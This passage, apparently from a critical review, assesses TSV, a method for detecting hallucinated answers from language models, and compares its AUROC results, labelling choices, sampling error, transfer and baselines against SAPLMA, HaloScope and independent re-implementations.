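The exemplar proportions worked about as well as the true ones, and even a 50/50 split lowered performance by at most 1.8 points. Park and colleagues attribute this to the confidence filter, which makes sense because the filter drops most of the answers whose labels depend on w.

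Changing the exemplars themselves did more harm. With Llama, an exemplar set split half and half lowered AUROC from 84.2% to 82.8% on TruthfulQA and from 85.8% to 82.5% on SciQ. Reversing the true proportions lowered it to 82.1% and 82.7%. On SciQ, half-and-half exemplars lowered AUROC by 3.3 points, while changing only w to half and half lowered it by 1.8. Some of the drop therefore probably comes from the first stage, which trains directly on the skewed exemplars. It's hard to say how severe this test was, because Park and colleagues don't give the true proportions, and reversing an 80–20 split changes the set much more than reversing a 55–45 split.

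### When the exemplars aren't a random sample

Using the exemplars' proportions for the unlabelled answers assumes that labels are "missing completely at random", meaning that whether an answer is labelled doesn't depend on the answer. Park and colleagues call this "a natural assumption for data collected in real-world settings". The assumption holds in their main experiments because they drew the exemplars at random, but it often fails in practice.

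Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023), in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?*, give the example of doctors who label sick patients first. Similarly, a set of exemplars built from complaints about a chatbot would contain far too many hallucinations, because users report wrong answers more often than right ones. *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) explains that pseudo-labels become biased when labelling depends on the class in this way. According to *Towards Semi-supervised Learning with Non-random Missing Labels* (2023), the resulting errors can reinforce themselves during training. TSV is less prone to this because it assigns its pseudo-labels only once.

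The tests with skewed exemplars roughly cover this kind of failure, but they don't cover selection by difficulty, which may be just as common. Ahfock and McLachlan (2019), in *On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning*, examined several real datasets that experts had partly labelled and concluded that the missing labels were related to how hard the cases were to classify. Someone labelling a chatbot's answers might likewise skip those that are half right or take an hour to check. The class proportions could still be correct, but the exemplars would all be clear-cut, and the confidence filter would add more clear-cut answers. The detector would therefore get little training on borderline answers, where users need it most.

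Whoever deploys TSV can avoid both problems with fairly little work by drawing 32 or 64 answers at random from the model's logs and labelling all of them, including those that are hard to judge. They would need to repeat this if users started asking different kinds of questions, because the old exemplars would no longer be a random sample of the model's answers.

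## Results against other detectors, and how well they hold up

TSV had the highest AUROC in seven of the eight main comparisons that Park and colleagues ran, which covered four datasets and two models. The table sets it beside four of its eleven rivals. In each cell, the first score is for Llama-3.1-8B and the second for Qwen-2.5-7B (AUROC in %):

| Detector | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
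|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71.4 / 65.1 | 76.3 / 50.2 | 52.6 / 53.4 | 50.3 / 51.2 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 57.0 / 61.7 | 80.2 / 62.3 | 67.9 / 58.6 | 60.0 / 63.4 |
| HaloScope | 70.6 / 81.3 | 76.2 / 73.4 | 76.1 / 76.6 | 62.7 / 65.7 |
| SAPLMA (all labels) | 78.2 / 81.7 | 83.7 / 82.0 | 77.3 / 81.5 | 62.8 / 67.9 |
| TSV (32 or 64 exemplars) | 84.2 / 87.3 | 84.0 / 79.8 | 85.8 / 82.0 | 76.1 / 73.8 |
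| TSV (all labels) | 85.5 / 88.7 | 87.2 / 84.2 | 88.6 / 84.8 | 78.0 / 76.2 |

The paper's main claim is that TSV beats the state of the art on TruthfulQA by 12.8 points. With Llama, TSV scored 84.2% and perplexity scored 71.4%. Perplexity was the best competing detector in that test that doesn't train on true labels, but it is an odd baseline because it barely beats guessing on SciQ and NQ Open.

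SAPLMA comes closer to TSV, which leads it by 6.0 points on the same test. Any lead is impressive given how many more labels SAPLMA had. On TriviaQA, where SAPLMA had more than 7,000 labels and TSV had 64, the two detectors tied on Llama and SAPLMA led by 2.2 points on Qwen. When TSV also had all the labels, it led SAPLMA by 2.2 points.

### Sampling error

Park and colleagues report a TruthfulQA score of 84.2 ± 0.2 with Llama. The 0.2 is the standard deviation over three random seeds, so it measures how much the result varies when training starts differently. Which 204 questions are in the test set matters a lot more, and the 0.2 doesn't account for that.

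The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a rough estimate. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ truthful and n₂ hallucinated answers, the squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random truthful answers both score higher than one random hallucinated answer. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random truthful answer scores higher than two random hallucinated ones. With A = 0.842 and 102 answers in each class, Q₁ is about 0.727 and Q₂ about 0.770, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points. The 95% interval for A runs from roughly 79% to 90%.

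The 13.6-point lead over HaloScope on this test is too large to be luck. The 6.0-point lead over SAPLMA is less certain. It would be about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores had independent errors, but both detectors scored the same answers, so their errors partly cancel and the true figure is probably nearer 2.

NQ Open is better evidence. With Llama, TSV leads SAPLMA by 13.3 points on its 902 test questions, a gap of more than five standard errors even if none of the sampling error in the two scores cancels out.

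### Older and larger models

TSV's lead over HaloScope on TruthfulQA depends on the model. With the older Llama-2-7B-chat, the lead was only 2.3 points (80.9% against 78.6%), which is within sampling error. For that model, Park and colleagues copied the other detectors' scores from the HaloScope paper instead of running them again. HaloScope may suit Llama-2 better, or its inventors may have tuned it better than Park and colleagues did. On TriviaQA, TSV's lead was 7.8 points with both generations of Llama.

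For larger models, Park and colleagues write that TSV improves on its results with the smaller ones. In fact, three of the four scores went down (AUROC in %):

| Model | TSV, TruthfulQA | SAPLMA, TruthfulQA | TSV, SciQ | SAPLMA, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.2 | 78.2 | 85.8 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.6 | 70.2 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.3 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 81.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 89.7 | 83.8 |

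The only improvement, SciQ with Qwen, is the example the paper gives in its text. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, SAPLMA's score fell by even more than TSV's, so the drop isn't specific to TSV. Perhaps the larger model's mistakes are harder to detect. TSV still beat all four other methods in this smaller comparison, though it led SAPLMA by only 0.5 points on TruthfulQA with the larger Qwen.

### Labels and answer length

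All these scores rely on BLEURT labels, and similarity to a reference answer is a shaky test of truth, since changing one word can make a true answer false. Park and colleagues therefore repeated part of the comparison with GPT-4o as the judge. It saw the question, a list of reference answers and the model's answer, and decided whether the answer was consistent with any of the references (AUROC in %):

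| Detector and labels | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, SciQ | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, GPT-4o | 63.3 | 66.9 | 63.4 | 77.0 |
| SAPLMA, GPT-4o | 70.7 | 72.6 | 67.7 | 79.6 |
| TSV, GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 85.6 |
| TSV, BLEURT | 84.2 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 82.0 |

TSV's best-known result falls from 84.2% to 75.1%. Park and colleagues tuned most of their settings on this test, so some of the original score may have come from fitting peculiarities of BLEURT's scoring. The ranking looks much more reliable than the individual scores, because TSV still beats every other detector they tested, and its lead over SAPLMA with Qwen on TruthfulQA grows from 5.6 points to 19.5.

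Other work gives good reason to worry about similarity-based labels. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) scored six detectors twice, first with labels from ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and then with labels from GPT-4o-mini. In the worst case, the AUROC of the perplexity detector on NQ Open with a Mistral model fell from 85.2% with ROUGE labels to 58.4% with GPT-4o-mini labels. They call this a 45.9% drop because they divide the difference by the lower score.

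Three people also checked 200 answers. The judge matched their labels better than ROUGE did. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.83, compared with 0.57 for ROUGE. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would do better on typical answers.

Janiak and colleagues didn't test BLEURT, TSV, HaloScope or SAPLMA. They did test BERTScore, which compares meanings as BLEURT does, and it agreed with the GPT-4o-mini labels less well than ROUGE did. Comparing meanings may therefore not be enough for BLEURT to avoid ROUGE's problems.

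Wrong answers also tended to be longer. A detector that uses only an answer's length averaged 67.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and 69.3% with Mistral. Averaging the length over several sampled answers raised this to 72.1% and 71.3%, not far below semantic entropy at 77.3% and 73.2%.

TSV could learn to use length too, since nothing in its training prevents it. Park and colleagues ask for concise answers, which should reduce differences in length, but Janiak and colleagues found that models often ignored such instructions. Length alone probably can't account for scores in the mid-80s, but it could account for part of them. Running a length-only detector on the same test answers would have been an easy way to check.

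### Transfer to other datasets

A TSV trained on one dataset can detect hallucinations on another. With Llama-3.1-8B, a TSV trained on TruthfulQA scored 79.8% on TriviaQA. This was lower than the 84.0% for a TSV trained on TriviaQA itself, but higher than the 76.2% for HaloScope trained on TriviaQA.

This seems to conflict with the results in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues trained five detectors on answers from RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. AUROC ranged from 48% to 55%, about what guessing would give. The five detectors were SAPLMA; ReDeEP, which tracks how a model uses supplied documents; and three simpler classifiers that read the model's internal values. TSV and HaloScope weren't among them.

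The two experiments require very different amounts of generalization. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA both contain short factual questions that the model answers from memory, and Park and colleagues use the same prompt for both. RAGTruth includes summaries and texts written from structured data, and a hallucination there is a statement that the source material doesn't support. A detector could easily generalize between TruthfulQA and TriviaQA but fail on RAGTruth.

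Results for SAPLMA fit this explanation. Mi, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Consistency as a Bridge*, trained it on three datasets at a time and tested it on a fourth, again with a version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the truthful and hallucinated classes, was lower than when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. The score fell from 77.1% to 73.9% on TriviaQA, from 73.0% to 65.8% on NQ Open, and from 70.0% to 56.2% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

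An ordinary probe can also transfer fairly well between sets of short factual questions, so TSV's 79.8% is believable but isn't evidence that steering makes a detector more general. A TSV trained on short answers may well fail on summaries.

Dubanowska and colleagues also found a shortcut that can make a detector look better than it is. In RAGTruth, 86% of Llama-2-7B's texts written from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of its other answers. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data and nothing else had an AUROC of 71.2%, between SAPLMA's 70.4% and ReDeEP's 73.2%.

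Something similar could happen within TruthfulQA if the model gets certain kinds of question wrong more often than others. TSV would then score well by detecting the kind of question rather than whether the answer is true. The transfer to TriviaQA is decent evidence against this, because a shortcut specific to TruthfulQA's questions shouldn't help much with trivia.

### The strength of the baselines

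Beating HaloScope may not be strong evidence that a detector works well, because other methods beat it by wide margins in OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, HaloScope averaged 60.6%, compared with 76.0% for perplexity, a far simpler method, and 81.0% for SAPLMA. Across four models, HaloScope's average ranged from 56.6% to 60.9% and SAPLMA's from 74.0% to 81.0%.

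Sharon Li co-wrote the TSV, HaloScope and OpenHalDet papers, so bias against HaloScope is unlikely to explain its results on the OpenHalDet benchmark. The set-up may have hurt HaloScope, though, because OpenHalDet by default averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens, and HaloScope was designed for the last token. The benchmark doesn't include TSV.

OpenHalDet also includes MIND, a 2024 method that needs no truth labels and trains on the hidden states a model produces as it writes. MIND averaged between 75.4% and 78.4% on question answering, at least 16 points above HaloScope with every model. Park and colleagues didn't compare TSV with MIND, which would have been a more demanding test than HaloScope.

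In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) are harsher still, arguing that much of the field's progress comes from badly built benchmarks. They tested 22 detectors, again without TSV. With Llama-3.3-70B, HaloScope scored 51% on TruthfulQA and 67% on HaluBench, a mixed set of questions. SAPLMA scored 75% and 91%. They describe HaloScope's HaluBench result as near chance, which is too severe for 67%. MIND did no better than HaloScope on HaluBench, but they had written their own version of MIND, so this result isn't conclusive.

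Hussain and Kantarcioglu object mainly to datasets that supply ready-made answers. In four of their six datasets, the prompt contains the text of a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. On one such dataset, HaluEval, a method that compared only the words of the two answers reached 98% without using anything from inside the model. When they had the model write its own HaluEval answers, the score of their own probe, DRIFT, dropped from 96% to 62%.

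That flaw can't have inflated TSV's scores, because the models wrote their own answers and the prompts contained no ready-made ones to compare. It is a bigger concern for Lee and colleagues' test, described earlier, in which a plain probe beat TSV on ready-made answers.

Subtler cues such as length or hesitant phrasing can still appear in a model's own answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also warn against drawing conclusions from one or two datasets and a single model. The main comparison for TSV is broader than that, but the tests with larger models, GPT-4o labels and Llama-2 each cover only two datasets.

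The comparison with SAPLMA seems to deserve the most attention, because SAPLMA was one of the strongest detectors on both benchmarks and TSV's lead over it is the smallest.

### A re-implementation by another group

For their comparison, Mi and colleagues built their own version of TSV and tested it on four models' answers to questions from TriviaQA, MMLU, NQ Open and HaluEval. They labelled the answers using text matching and a model that checks whether one text implies another, and used GPT-4o-mini for the unclear cases. People agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample of 800, so the labels are probably more accurate than BLEURT's.

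The table shows macro-F1 and then accuracy, both in % and averaged over the four datasets. LapEigvals is a classifier that uses patterns in the model's attention.

| Model | LapEigvals | SAPLMA | TSV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.3 / 74.2 | 73.9 / 75.4 | 70.7 / 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 70.8 / 76.7 | 72.8 / 79.7 | 71.9 / 79.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 72.9 / 76.2 | 74.9 / 78.2 | 73.3 / 76.2 |
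| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 72.4 / 73.6 | 73.9 / 74.9 | 74.2 / 75.7 |

TSV is competitive here but no longer the best detector. SAPLMA has a higher macro-F1 on three of the four models, by 0.8 to 3.3 points. Much of the gap comes from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, where TSV trails by 8.5 points with the smaller Llama. Park and colleagues did not test TSV on multiple-choice questions.

Macro-F1 is a better measure than accuracy here because most of the answers are truthful. The 70-billion-parameter Llama answered about 86% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so a detector that called every answer truthful would be about 86% accurate. TSV's accuracy on that test was 85.4%, and SAPLMA's was 83.1%.

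The sharpest disagreement with the original paper is on NQ Open. Park and colleagues found that TSV beat SAPLMA by 13.3 points of AUROC with Llama-3.1-8B, a lead too large to be chance. Mi and colleagues found SAPLMA ahead by 2.0 points of macro-F1 with the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two metrics aren't directly comparable, and the labels differ. Mi and colleagues also used validation data to choose SAPLMA's layer from eight candidates, and a better-tuned SAPLMA could explain much of the change.

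They chose TSV's layer by a rule of thumb about depth instead of tuning it for each dataset, which was less favourable to TSV than the original setup. But they trained the vector on more labelled answers, 2,000 instead of 32 or 64, and added a small neural network to classify the steered embeddings. Their experiment therefore tests TSV only with plentiful labels, a setting where Park and colleagues had reported an advantage over SAPLMA on every dataset.
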